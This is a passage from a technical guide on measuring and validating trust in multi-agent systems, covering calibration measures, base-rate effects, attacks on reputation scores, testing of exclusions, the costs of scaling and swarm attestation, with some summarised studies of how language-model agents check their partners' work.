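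Matching reliance to reliability is not enough either. Suppose an operator accepts 80 percent of the reports from a drone that is right 80 percent of the time. Subtracting one figure from the other gives zero, the score for perfect calibration, even though she loses points. Out of 100 reports, she accepts 64 correct ones and 16 wrong ones, and loses 80 points. With these stakes the threshold is 0.9, so she shouldn't accept any of this drone's reports unread. Comparing the share of correct reports an operator accepts with the share of wrong ones is more useful. Both shares are 80 percent for this operator, but they are 97.5 and 10 percent for the operator who studies the pictures.

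With the more reliable drone, studying the pictures improves her decisions by only about 6 points and costs 30, so she should stop.

In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the scenario with an unreliable robot had the highest mean trust, 73.23, and the lowest task success rate, 33.41 percent. The people were simulated, so the result depends on the modellers' assumptions and is weak evidence about real operators. But it shows how a manager who chose a team by trust alone could pick the one least likely to succeed at its task.

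### Trust between AI agents

AI agents built on language models increasingly work in teams, where each has to decide whether to check the others' work. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, June 2026) measures an agent's trust by how much less it pays for checking than the same model does without memory of earlier games. The comparison is needed because some models check much more than others from the start.

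Four agents need a four-part password to escape a room. Each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle. For the other puzzles, it sees who has endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay a coin to see and solve another puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all surviving agents, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Agents that escape keep their unspent coins. Three of the agents run the model being tested, and the fourth, D, gives right or wrong answers according to a script.

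| Model | Checks per game, no memory | With memory, D always right | Change | With memory, after D fails in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

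With a reliable partner, the four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 percent. Much of this drop must reflect trust in the rest of the team, although Chen describes it as trust in a proven partner. Without memory, GPT-5.1 aimed only 7 percent of its checks at D's puzzle, or about 0.2 per game. Its checking fell by 2.4 checks per game, so most of the drop came from checking the other agents, which were copies of itself, less often.

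Most models checked more in later games when D failed in the first game, though the failure made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6's total. When D instead failed after three good games, Sonnet made 2.87 checks per game and Claude Opus 4.6 made 2.51, compared with 2.20 and 1.33 when D never failed. After failures, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on D. In the test with one early failure, the two Claude models spread theirs over the whole team, much like an operator with system-wide trust.

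Trust recovered more slowly than it had first grown, and for most models the recovery was incomplete after 11 games. Recovery also depended on when the failures happened. Sonnet later aimed 57 percent of its checks at D's puzzle if D had failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24 percent if D had failed in games 1 and 5, even though the second failure was then more recent. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 percent. The total number of checks hardly differed, so the timing mainly affected whose puzzles these models checked.

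Gemini 2.5 Flash checked constantly and did worst. An agent that spends a round checking can't volunteer in that round, and if all of them check, one dies. In the tests with failures, 99 percent of this model's deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered, and only 44 percent of its agents survived, compared with 84 percent for GPT-5.1. Constant checking can therefore cause failure through indecision, at least where delay is dangerous, as in a rescue. But Chen compared different models rather than varying how much one model checked, so part of the gap may reflect other weaknesses in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The samples were also small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures.

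Chen's measure shows how much a model's checking changes, but not how much checking would be best. Chu and Huang calculate the best choice directly in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (October 2026). They wrote 324 scenarios with known costs and probabilities, each with three decisions about whether to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner. Of the seven models they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in all three decisions in 97 percent of scenarios. The others did so in 57 to 82 percent.

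The models often tested their partners needlessly. In 32 scenarios where a test wasn't worth the cost, Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 needless tests would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, also made the opposite mistake and skipped tests that were worth paying for.

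A model can also adjust its reliance in the right direction in response to evidence and still rely on its partner too little. In one scenario, the cheapest plan was to keep a basic contract if the partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract if it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 instead chose the performance contract after a success and a guaranteed contract after a failure. A measure based only on changes in behaviour would show that both models trusted a successful partner more than a failed one. Chu and Huang compared the models' choices with the cheapest plan and found that both had paid for too much protection after either outcome.

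## Checking that a trust score is right

Chu and Huang could tell when a model trusted its partner too little because they had set the costs and probabilities themselves. An engineer with a new trust score for drones doesn't have that advantage. Before any decision depends on the score, she should compare it with outcomes, count its mistakes when a realistic share of the drones are attackers, try attacking the score itself, and test it while low-scoring drones are being excluded.

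### Comparing scores with outcomes

If a score is calibrated, about 90 percent of the reports scored 0.9 turn out to be right. Few reports get exactly the same score, so the usual solution, as *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) explains for AI forecasters, is to sort them into bands and compare each band's average score with its success rate. Suppose a ground crew has checked 500 reports:

| Score band | Reports | Average score | Share right | Gap |
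|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 150 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 250 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 |

The average gap, weighted by the number of reports, is 0.055. This is the *expected calibration error*. The largest gap, 0.09, is the *maximum calibration error*, which *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025) lists among the common measures for programs that predict bugs in new code. The small average is misleading if the drones accept only reports that score above 0.9, because they then rely on the top band, where 86 percent of the reports are right.

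*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that using more bands leaves fewer cases in each, which makes the results noisier. If the top band held only 25 reports and 3 were wrong, the engineer couldn't conclude much, because a perfectly calibrated score would produce at least 3 errors about one time in eight.

A score can be right on average but wrong for each kind of terrain. In the earlier example, 900 of 920 "clear" reports were right on the outskirts and 500 of 600 were right near the town centre. If every report had a score of 0.92, the score would look well calibrated overall, since 1,400 of the 1,520 reports were right. But only 83 percent were right near the centre, so the other drones would skip squares there that they should search again. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) found a similar pattern in an AI model,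 whose confidence looked nearly right overall but was 0.22 too high on questions with eleven or more options. The engineer should therefore test the score separately on each kind of terrain.

She can correct a miscalibrated score by replacing 0.95 with 0.86. She needs new reports to test the correction, because 0.86 was calculated from the old ones and will always fit them. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) uses separate data for this reason.

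The *Brier score* needs no bands. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the report was right and 0 if it was wrong:

| Report | Score | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| E | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 0.74, so the Brier score is 0.74/5, or 0.148. A lower score is better. Report C alone accounts for two-thirds of the total.

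*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a Brier score of 0 as perfect calibration, which is slightly imprecise. If all five reports had scored 0.6, the scores would have been perfectly calibrated, because three of the five were right. But the Brier score would have been worse, at 0.24, because a constant score doesn't distinguish the right reports from the wrong ones. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) explains that the Brier score combines calibration with *refinement*, or how well the scores separate good cases from bad ones.

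Brier scores from different places aren't comparable, because they depend on how often reports there are right. On the outskirts, where 98 percent of "clear" reports are right, a constant score of 0.98 gets a Brier score of 0.02 without distinguishing right reports from wrong ones. These tests also apply only to scores meant as probabilities, so they can't validate EigenTrust's relative scores.

### When attackers are rare

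For a score that decides whom to exclude, a *false alarm* is a legitimate agent that it flags, and a *miss* is a malicious agent that it doesn't. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are malicious, and the score flags 95 percent of malicious agents and 5 percent of legitimate ones. On average it flags

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 990 = 9.5 + 49.5 = 59

agents. Only 9.5 of the 59 are malicious, or 16 percent, so about five exclusions in six are mistakes.

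Catching every malicious agent would hardly help, because only 10 of 59.5 flagged agents would be malicious. Cutting false alarms to 1 percent would raise the malicious share to about half. The share also depends heavily on the number of attackers. With 250 malicious agents, about 86 percent of the agents flagged by the original score would be malicious, so a test with many attackers can make excluding flagged agents look much safer than it will be in the field.

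Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works through a harder case, in which a computer network logs a million records a day and two intrusions affect 20 of them. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that flagged all 20 could raise a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson expected the person on duty to start ignoring a system with too many false alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around one in 100.

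A flag can trigger another check instead of an exclusion. If the 59 flagged agents take a second test with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 9 malicious agents and 2.5 legitimate ones fail both. Then 78 percent of exclusions are correct, but exclusions take longer and twice as many malicious agents are missed. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* likewise proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal. An honest drone behind a ridge may fail both tests for the same reason, so a second test doesn't help it.

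### Attacking the score

So far the malicious agents have not tried to avoid detection. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (Shahariar and Phillips, 2025) warns that even a vehicle with a good trust score can lie. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) assumes that attackers know the scoring rules. An engineer can test a trust score against such attackers by giving a colleague the formula and asking them to beat it, starting with four common attacks.

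| Attack | Sign | Usual countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating good and bad conduct | Recent conduct differs from the long record, or errors fall on important tasks | Compare short and long periods; make trust quicker to lose than to gain | Honest mistakes cost more |
| False accusations | One rater gives low ratings to many agents whom others rate highly | Give less weight to raters who often disagree with the rest | A lone witness who is right loses influence |
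| Collusion | Members of a group praise one another but get little praise from outside | Give more weight to ratings from outside the group | The swarm loses some of the group's real expertise |
| Re-entry under a new identity | A newcomer appears soon after an exclusion | Start newcomers with low trust; make identities costly | Honest newcomers get little to do |

An attacker that alternates between honest and dishonest behavior can choose when to lie. *IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) considers vehicles that warn one another of hazards, where a malicious vehicle reports potholes correctly to build up trust, then hides a serious accident. The trust system it proposes, also called IPEK, therefore scales rewards and penalties with the importance of the event. A vehicle with a trust value of 0.8 that lies once about a critical event drops to 0.265 and needs 43 correct reports about trivial events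 to recover. Honest vehicles can also lose trust. If witnesses misjudge one 1 time in 20, its trust drifts toward 0.79 on critical events and 0.91 on trivial ones.

To catch false accusations, IPEK compares each vehicle's ratings with the median rating of each target. An honest vehicle that has caught a liar disagrees with the others about that one vehicle, while an attacker disagrees about many. A vehicle whose ratings differ from the median by an average of 0.5 or more loses half its credibility each round. This works until attackers become the majority of raters, when they set the median and honest vehicles lose credibility.

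The countermeasures can also work against one another. Prost points out that harsher penalties give an agent more reason to abandon a damaged identity, so a new identity has to be worth less than a damaged one. If an untrusted drone has a score of 0.3 and newcomers start at 0.5, the drone gains by rejoining under a new identity. A rescue service can prevent most of this by issuing all the keys before take-off, but an open network cannot. Easily created identities also make false accusations and collusion easier, although radio signals can sometimes reveal that several identities share one transmitter.

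Prost also simulated a design that ranks authors by the weakest of several signals. Fake identities and groups of colluders lost rank once they cheated more than a little, but honest authors' ranks then matched the quality of their work less closely. Engineers should therefore measure how a countermeasure affects honest agents as well as attackers.

*A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025) proposes a model without ratings, in which agents judge their own ability and decide for themselves whether to take a task. Lygizou and Kalles argue that agents have no reason to leave and rejoin to shed a bad reputation, because nobody selects them by reputation. But a malicious agent also needs no reputation to take a task and do it badly, and they suggest financial penalties to deter this. Their simulations assumed honest and willing agents, so they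 have not yet tested whether the model resists attack.

### Testing with exclusions switched on

Once the swarm excludes drone 17, it receives no more of the drone's reports and can't learn whether the exclusion was a mistake. Drone 17 also stops rating its neighbours, which changes their scores. Excluding drones that score below 0.4 therefore produces different records from excluding those below 0.6, and records collected under one threshold don't show what would have happened under the other.

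Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a model that learns only from accepted cases can be badly wrong. Their example, restated in terms of loans, has two groups of applicants, one with nine-tenths of the people, and everyone would repay. A model that starts by accepting only the smaller group gets repayment data only from that group. Retraining on that data makes it predict, with as much confidence as its settings allow, that the larger group won't repay. The error persists because rejected applicants never get a loan to repay.

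Random checks can fill the gap. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system that screens content and passes low-risk items automatically. People audit some of the passed items, and those that were less likely to be chosen count for more. The rescue service could do the same with accepted "clear" reports. If it picks 50 of 1,000 at random, searches those squares again and finds one survivor, it should estimate that the drones missed about 20 in total. That estimate is rough because it rests on a single case. The service could also let a few excluded drones keep flying and record their reports without using them.

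Abasıkeleş-Turgut deals with the feedback by testing in two stages. She simulated 150 vehicles on a two-by-two-kilometre street grid for 1,000 seconds, with 40 recurring traffic events. Vehicles within 250 metres of an event could witness it, and honest ones sometimes misperceived it, with a probability of up to 10 percent at the edge of that range. Attackers made up 10 to 40 percent of the vehicles. Depending on the attack, they lied about serious events, about events in critical places, at regular intervals or at every opportunity. In half of the eight attacks, they also falsely rated honest vehicles 0 and accomplices 1. The study compared IPEK over 4,080 runs with the Beta reputation system and with TCEMD, which recomputes trust in each round from the latest ratings.

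In the first stage, no method excluded any vehicles. The main measure was the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen attacker scored lower than a randomly chosen honest vehicle. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC requires no threshold, so methods with different scales can be compared fairly.

In the second stage, each method excluded vehicles whose trust stayed below a threshold for three rounds in a row. Abasıkeleş-Turgut chose each method's best threshold on one attack, in which 25 percent of vehicles lied about serious events and falsified ratings. She then kept the thresholds fixed for all the other tests, at 0.39 for IPEK, 0.70 for Beta and 0.60 for TCEMD. These are the results for two attacks with 25 percent attackers and false ratings:

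| | IPEK | Beta | TCEMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lies about serious events** | | | |
| AUC without exclusions | 0.904 | 0.785 | 0.670 |
| Attackers excluded | 89.5% | 76.7% | 79.1% |
| Honest vehicles excluded | 7.8% | 21.3% | 39.3% |
| **Lies at every opportunity** | | | |
| AUC without exclusions | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.855 |
| Attackers excluded | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Honest vehicles excluded | 14.4% | 49.7% | 32.9% |

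When attackers lied at every opportunity, IPEK and Beta separated them from honest vehicles almost equally well, but Beta also excluded half of the honest vehicles because false ratings had pushed their scores below its fixed threshold. Measuring only separation would not have revealed these wrongful exclusions, and counting only exclusions would have made it look as if Beta couldn't tell attackers from honest vehicles.

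Across all eight attacks with up to 25 percent attackers, IPEK excluded 0.9 to 15.5 percent of honest vehicles, while Beta excluded 7.8 to 49.7 percent and TCEMD excluded 26.0 to 41.4 percent. IPEK usually took longer than Beta to exclude an attacker, averaging 178 to 445 seconds.

Excluding vehicles improved or worsened later decisions, depending on the share of attackers. When up to 25 percent of vehicles were attackers who falsified ratings, excluding some of them removed false ratings and made later decisions more accurate. When 30 percent were attackers who lied at every opportunity, IPEK excluded so many honest vehicles that its later decisions got worse. Above about one-third attackers, all three methods failed against false ratings. In the worst case, with 40 percent attackers, IPEK excluded practically every honest vehicle and only 5 percent of the attackers. IPEK still worked with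 40 percent attackers when they falsified only their reports and rated others honestly.

The comparison is careful, but it may favour IPEK. Abasıkeleş-Turgut set the thresholds using an attack that IPEK was designed to catch, and she added its credibility test after seeing the need for it in the same family of scenarios. She acknowledges that she didn't use an independent scenario for validation. The simulation also had no lost messages.

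Attackers would also be harder to single out if they were rare. When 10 percent of vehicles were attackers that lied about serious events and falsified ratings, IPEK caught 93.8 percent of them and excluded 1.9 percent of honest vehicles. If those rates held when only 1 percent of vehicles were attackers, two-thirds of the vehicles it excluded would be honest.

### Finding out the truth

All these figures depend on knowing which vehicles were attackers. This is easy in a simulation, because the program assigns the attackers. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes VeReMi, a public dataset of simulated vehicle messages with a correct label for each of five kinds of false position. *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) compares trust methods, including MATE, against a known list of legitimate robots and real objects. It gives a precision of zero to any method that retains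 no robots, so a method can't score well by rejecting every robot.

In the field, nobody has such a list. A captured drone doesn't report that it has been captured, and a square that everyone believes is empty may never get a second search. Testing without exclusions is also dangerous in a real rescue if it means acting on an attacker's reports. During exercises, the engineer can instead compute the scores without acting on them, hide dummies in known squares, and have a colleague take over drones she chose in advance. This gives her reliable answers, but only about the faults and attacks she thought to stage.

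For real missions she may need expert judgement. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses a similar problem in medicine, where a treatment decision can leave it unknown whether a patient could have recovered. It evaluates predictions for these patients against experts' estimates and keeps these patients separate from those whose outcomes are known. A rescue service could likewise report two sets of results, one for squares that were searched and one for squares where experts only estimated whether the drones had missed anyone.

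The evidence used to test a score must also be independent of the evidence used to compute it. Suppose drone 17's score measures how often its neighbours agree with it, and the engineer validates the score by checking whether they agree with it on the next flight. If smoke blocks all the drones' cameras, they will agree that every square is empty. The score will pass the test with a success rate near 100 percent, even if there are survivors in those squares. To find the mistake, she would have to send a ground crew to some of the squares, chosen at random, without telling the crew what the drones had reported.

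## How the cost of a trust measure grows

A score that passes these checks with 50 drones may still be useless with 5,000, because the swarm can't compute it in time. Before anyone builds the measure, an engineer can estimate how much each drone will have to compute, store and send.

### Five kinds of cost

Computing time, memory, messages, energy and delay grow at different rates, so one of them usually becomes a problem long before the others. Suppose each of 10,000 drones scores all the others. Each score consists of two counts and a time, or about 12 bytes, so a drone needs only about 120 kilobytes of memory. Bhatt and colleagues measured 0.08 milliseconds for one update, so updating all of a drone's scores once takes about 0.8 seconds.

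Radio capacity is the first limit a growing swarm reaches. In a swarm of 10,000 drones, a drone that announces its scores for all the others at 16 bytes each sends 160 kilobytes, which takes about 5 seconds on a radio that carries 250 kilobits a second. If all the drones take turns on one channel, a single round takes 14 hours. If each drone scores only ten neighbours, its announcement takes 5 milliseconds, and drones that are far apart can transmit at the same time.

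A drone uses more energy the more bytes it sends and receives, and energy use can be very uneven across the swarm. Drone 31, the only link between drone 17 and the base, has to relay other drones' messages as well as send its own, so its battery may run out while the average drone has plenty of charge left. The engineer should therefore estimate energy use for the busiest drone as well as the average one.

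A message's delay depends on how many hops it makes. At 20 milliseconds a hop, a message takes about 2 seconds to cross a row of 100 drones, however fast their processors are.

Doubling the size of the swarm shows how the cost of a trust measure grows. If the cost doubles, it grows linearly. If it quadruples, it grows quadratically, and if it rises by a fixed amount, it grows logarithmically. If the cost is roughly squared, it grows exponentially, as the number of joint states does in model checking.

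### Counting scores and recommendations

A swarm of n agents keeps n(n − 1) scores if each agent scores every other agent, but only 10n if each scores ten neighbours.

| | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, ten neighbours each | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Scores, every agent scores every other | 9,900 | 999,000 | 99,990,000 |
| Recommendations, every score goes to every third party | 970,200 | about 1 billion | about 1 trillion |

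The last row also counts recommendations. If drone 31 sends its score for drone 17 to every other drone except drone 17, and all the drones do the same for every score they hold, the swarm delivers n(n − 1)(n − 2) recommendations. Doubling the swarm multiplies that number by about eight.

Scoring only neighbours avoids this, but then a drone has no score for drones that aren't its neighbours. To get one, it can query its ten neighbours. If they each forward the query to ten neighbours, and those forward it once more, the swarm may send 1,110 queries about one drone. Most of them will reach drones that have already received the query, so a limit of one or two hops loses little information in a compact swarm. It loses more in a spread-out swarm, where the only drone that has worked with the one being scored may be five hops away.

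### Keeping fewer scores

Judging only some members also cuts the number of scores. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed DualTrust, a trust model for swarms that defend computer networks. *Trust Management Considerations For the Cooperative Infrastructure Defense Framework* describes one such defence, in which small programs called Sensors move from computer to computer looking for anything unusual. They report to a Sentinel, a program that stays on one computer and combines their findings. A Sergeant sets the policy for the whole group of computers.

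*Trust Management in Swarm-Based Autonomic Computing Systems* argues that monitoring the managers instead of the Sensors makes trust management "much more scalable" while still protecting the swarm. If 10,000 Sensors report to 100 managers, the managers need 9,900 scores to rate one another, while the Sensors would need almost 100 million.

The drawback is that no one has a score for an individual Sensor. This matters little because Sensors are short-lived and would hardly have time to build up a record. It matters more for drones, since a rescue service that scored only its group leaders would have no score for drone 17, whose camera is fogged. A captured leader could also misreport everything its group had found.

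*Trust as a Field* (Islam, 2026) proposes scoring places instead of vehicles. The trust value at a point on a road is an average of the trust scores of the vehicles around it, with nearer vehicles counting for more. A program that divides a kilometre of road into 100 pieces stores 100 values, regardless of how many vehicles are on the road.

This average can hide which car is malicious. Suppose three cars drive in a row. The middle one is malicious and has a trust score of 0, and the other two are honest and have scores of 1. Islam weights each car by exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is its distance from the point and σ sets how far a car's influence reaches. If the cars are σ apart, the trust value is 0.55 at the malicious car and 0.65 at each honest one. A driver who used a threshold of 0.7 would distrust all three.

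Islam's method also takes the vehicles' scores as given, so vehicles still have to calculate them, though the method may let them do so less often. In one simulation, a neural network reconstructed the values along a 1,000-metre road from measurements at six roadside units, with a typical error of 0.039, compared with 0.055 for a network that ignored how vehicles move. The more accurate network required every vehicle's path. The basic road simulation had only 35 vehicles, and Islam reports no running times, so any reduction in computation has yet to be measured.

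### Tables that double with each parent

The effort needed to measure trust in the internals of a single drone depends on how its parts influence one another. In a Bayesian network, a two-valued node with k two-valued parents needs a table of 2ᵏ rows, which is 8 rows for three parents and 1,048,576 for 20. An expert who filled in one row a minute without stopping would need about two years to complete the table for 20 parents.

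DiLuoffo and Michalson warn that existing ways of evaluating trust quickly become intractable because many variables are interrelated. Their limit on the number of parents per node greatly reduces the number of rows needed. With at most three parents per node, a network of 50 nodes needs at most 400 rows, while a single table covering every combination of the 50 nodes would need about 10¹⁵.

The engineer can often keep all 20 influences by grouping them. If she sorts the 20 parts into four groups of five and gives each group a summary node that records whether it works, she needs four tables of 32 rows and one of 16, or 144 rows in total. But the summary nodes lose information about combinations of faults in different groups. A slightly dim camera and a slightly weak lamp may each be harmless but together leave the drone unable to see. If they are in different groups, both summaries can record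 "works", and the final node can't represent the problem.

Small tables also don't guarantee a quick answer. *Exact inference* means calculating a probability in the network without approximation, and it can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle. If each condition in a puzzle involves three yes-or-no facts, the engineer can write each condition as a node with three parents, then link the conditions in a chain of nodes with two parents each. The last node is true only if every condition holds, so she can find out whether the puzzle has a solution by checking whether that node's probability is above zero. A method that did this quickly for every network would prove that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists think is false.

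Exact inference is still easy in many useful networks. If only one path connects any two nodes, the time it takes grows in proportion to the total size of the tables. Arrows from one supplier to two cameras that both feed the detector create a second path between the supplier and the detector. One such loop adds little computation, but if dozens interlock, the calculation may have to track many nodes at once. Sampling can then give an approximate answer, as with large mission models.

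### Testing whether a network can resist attackers

Some swarm algorithms take little computation to run but only work on suitable networks, and checking whether a network is suitable takes a great deal of computation. One of them, W-MSR, lets drones agree on a value without identifying which drones are malicious. Each drone ignores the F highest and F lowest values it receives and averages the rest with its own. If at most F of its neighbours are malicious, they can't shift its average far by sending extreme values.

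Ignoring values can also stop honest drones from agreeing. Suppose 25 drones fly on each side of a ridge. Each is linked to the 24 others on its side and to one partner on the far side. One side proposes a heading of 90 degrees and the other 180. With F = 1, every drone on the first side receives twenty-four 90s and one 180, throws out the 180 as the highest value, and stays at 90. Every drone on the other side throws out its single 90 as the lowest value and stays at 180, so the two sides never agree.

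An attacker would have to remove 25 drones to split this network, which makes it excellent by the usual standard. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) uses this example, for any even number of members, to show why W-MSR needs a stricter property called *r-robustness*. A group is *r-reachable* if at least one of its members has at least r neighbours outside the group. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups with no members in common, at least one is r-reachable. In the example, no drone has more than one neighbour on the other side, so the network is only 1-robust. W-MSR is certain to work if the network is (2F + 1)-robust, which means 3-robust to tolerate one malicious neighbour.

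The obvious test is to try every pair of groups. Each drone can be in the first group, the second or neither, which gives about 3ⁿ/2 pairs. Ten drones give 28,501 pairs, excluding those with an empty group. Fifty drones give about 3.6 × 10²³, which would take a computer 11 million years to check at a billion pairs a second.

Zhang and colleagues prove that testing whether a network is r-robust is *coNP-complete* for every r of 2 or more. If a network isn't r-robust, two groups are enough to prove it, because anyone can quickly count the links and confirm that neither group is r-reachable. Problems whose "no" answers have such short proofs make up the class coNP. The harder part to prove is that this problem is at least as difficult as every other problem in the class, so a fast test for all networks would show that P = NP.

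The proof concerns the worst case. Zhang and colleagues also found that robustness and ordinary connectivity tend to occur together in several common models of random networks, so networks like the one on the ridge are rare in those models. This is less reassuring for a rescue swarm, because terrain splits drones into tight clusters with few links between them, which is the arrangement that causes trouble.

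*Determining r- and (r,s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming (2019)* speeds up the exact test by solving it with optimisation software. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022) say in *A Sample-Based Algorithm for Approximately Testing r-Robustness of a Digraph* that this helps in practice but doesn't provably slow the growth in computation.

Yi and colleagues instead use a program that samples drones at random and tries every way of dividing the sample into a first group, a second group and the rest. For each division, it works out where the unsampled drones would have to go. For instance, a drone with many neighbours outside the second group can't belong to that group, because it would make the group reachable. The program rejects the network if it finds two groups, each poorly connected to the drones outside it.

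The test has a margin of error, εn, where n is the number of drones. It always accepts a network that is (r + εn)-robust. The engineer can choose the probability that it rejects a network that isn't r-robust. If that probability is two-thirds per run, at least one of five runs will reject the network more than 99 percent of the time. The test may accept or reject a network that is r-robust but not (r + εn)-robust. For a fixed ε, the running time grows only in proportion to the number of links.

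But the fixed part of the computation is too large to carry out. For a margin of a tenth of the swarm and a one-third chance of error, the proof requires about 5,500 random draws, and no computer can try every way of dividing that many drones into three groups. Yi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest choosing a sample size that the computer can handle, but then the guarantee no longer holds.

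The method also suits only dense networks, because each drone must have more than 2r + εn neighbours. With ten neighbours each and r = 3, the margin εn can't exceed three links, so in a swarm of 10,000, ε is at most 0.0003. Yi and colleagues say their method is slower than the exhaustive search once ε falls to around 1/√n, which is 0.01 here. Sampling is still useful for finding weaknesses, although the engineer learns little if a small sample finds none. If the program rejects a network, it has found two weakly linked groups, and she can add links between them.

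It is often easier to build a network that is robust from the start. An r-robust network stays r-robust if each new drone links to at least r existing members, so the service can check this rule at each launch. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs (2017)* gives formulas for ring-like networks in which each member connects to the next k. Both approaches work only while the links last, and they keep breaking as the drones move.

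The consensus methods based on radio signals, such as that of Ballotta and colleagues, don't need r-robustness, so they avoid the test for it. They also need little computation, since updating the trust in a neighbour takes one addition per message.

### Checking a million devices through a tree

*Remote attestation* is a check that a device is running approved software. The device computes a short fingerprint of its program, using code and keys that malicious software can't alter, and sends it to a verifier. If one verifier checks devices one at a time, the total time grows at least in proportion to the number of devices.

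*SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) presented the first scheme for checking a whole swarm together. The verifier sends a request to one device, which passes it to its neighbours, which pass it to theirs. Each device's parent is the device that first sent it the request, so the requests form a tree. Each device then sends its parent its own fingerprint and two totals for the devices below it, the number checked and the number that passed. The parent compares the fingerprint with the approved one and adds the totals to its own. The first device signs the final result and sends it to the verifier.

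Devices on the same level work in parallel, so the time depends mainly on the number of levels. If each device has two children, a million devices form a tree with 19 levels below the top. On the faster of two small processors that Asokan and colleagues considered, a device in the middle of such a tree needs about 9 milliseconds of computing. Their simulations assume 20 milliseconds for each radio hop, once down and once up, so a level takes about 49 milliseconds. The signature at the top takes about 0.35 seconds. The estimate for the whole swarm is

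19 × 0.049 + 0.35 ≈ 1.3 seconds

The simulations of 10 to 1,000,000 devices show times of the same order. Doubling the swarm adds one level, or about 0.05 seconds. But if the million devices form a chain, each waits for the one behind it, so at about 45 milliseconds per device, the check takes 12.5 hours.

The amount of data a device stores and sends depends on its number of neighbours rather than the size of the swarm. A device with ten neighbours stores about 370 bytes and sends at most about 630 bytes per check. More children per parent make the tree shallower but give each parent more work. On the slower processor, two neighbours per device worked best for swarms of 10 or 100, and four worked best for swarms of 1,000 or 10,000.

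SEDA reduces this overhead by reporting less detail. The verifier learns how many devices passed but not which ones failed. Devices can also report which ones failed, but the messages then grow with the number of failures. Asokan and colleagues also assume that attackers change only software, never hardware, and that the links between devices stay the same during the check. A drone that flies out of range counts as compromised.

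One proposal for very large swarms is to check only a sample of the devices. In a swarm of 100,000, checking about 9 percent of the devices estimates the share that would pass to within 1 percentage point, at 95 percent confidence. This doesn't show that every device is sound, because a sample of that size would miss a single compromised device 91 percent of the time. The swarm would need 32 compromised devices for the sample to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

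Later schemes relax some of these assumptions. *Toward a Secure and Scalable Attestation* reports 5.3 seconds for a simulated network of 50,000 low-end devices. *slimIoT (2018)* describes the schemes DARPA, which looks for devices that go offline long enough for someone to tamper with them, and WISE, which sends fewer messages by checking only some devices each time. SEDA and several of its successors need every device to stay connected throughout the check, so *PADS (2018)* addresses swarms whose links change quickly.

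With *ERASMUS (2017)*, devices measure themselves on a schedule and the verifier collects the results later, so the devices needn't all be in contact at once. The verifier then knows only what each device was running at its last measurement. The open problems listed in the review *Remote Attestation (2021)* still included identifying the faulty devices in a swarm and handling changing networks.

Like a valid signature, a passed attestation doesn't show that drone 17's reports are right, since the approved software may itself have a bug.

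### Running times from 2026

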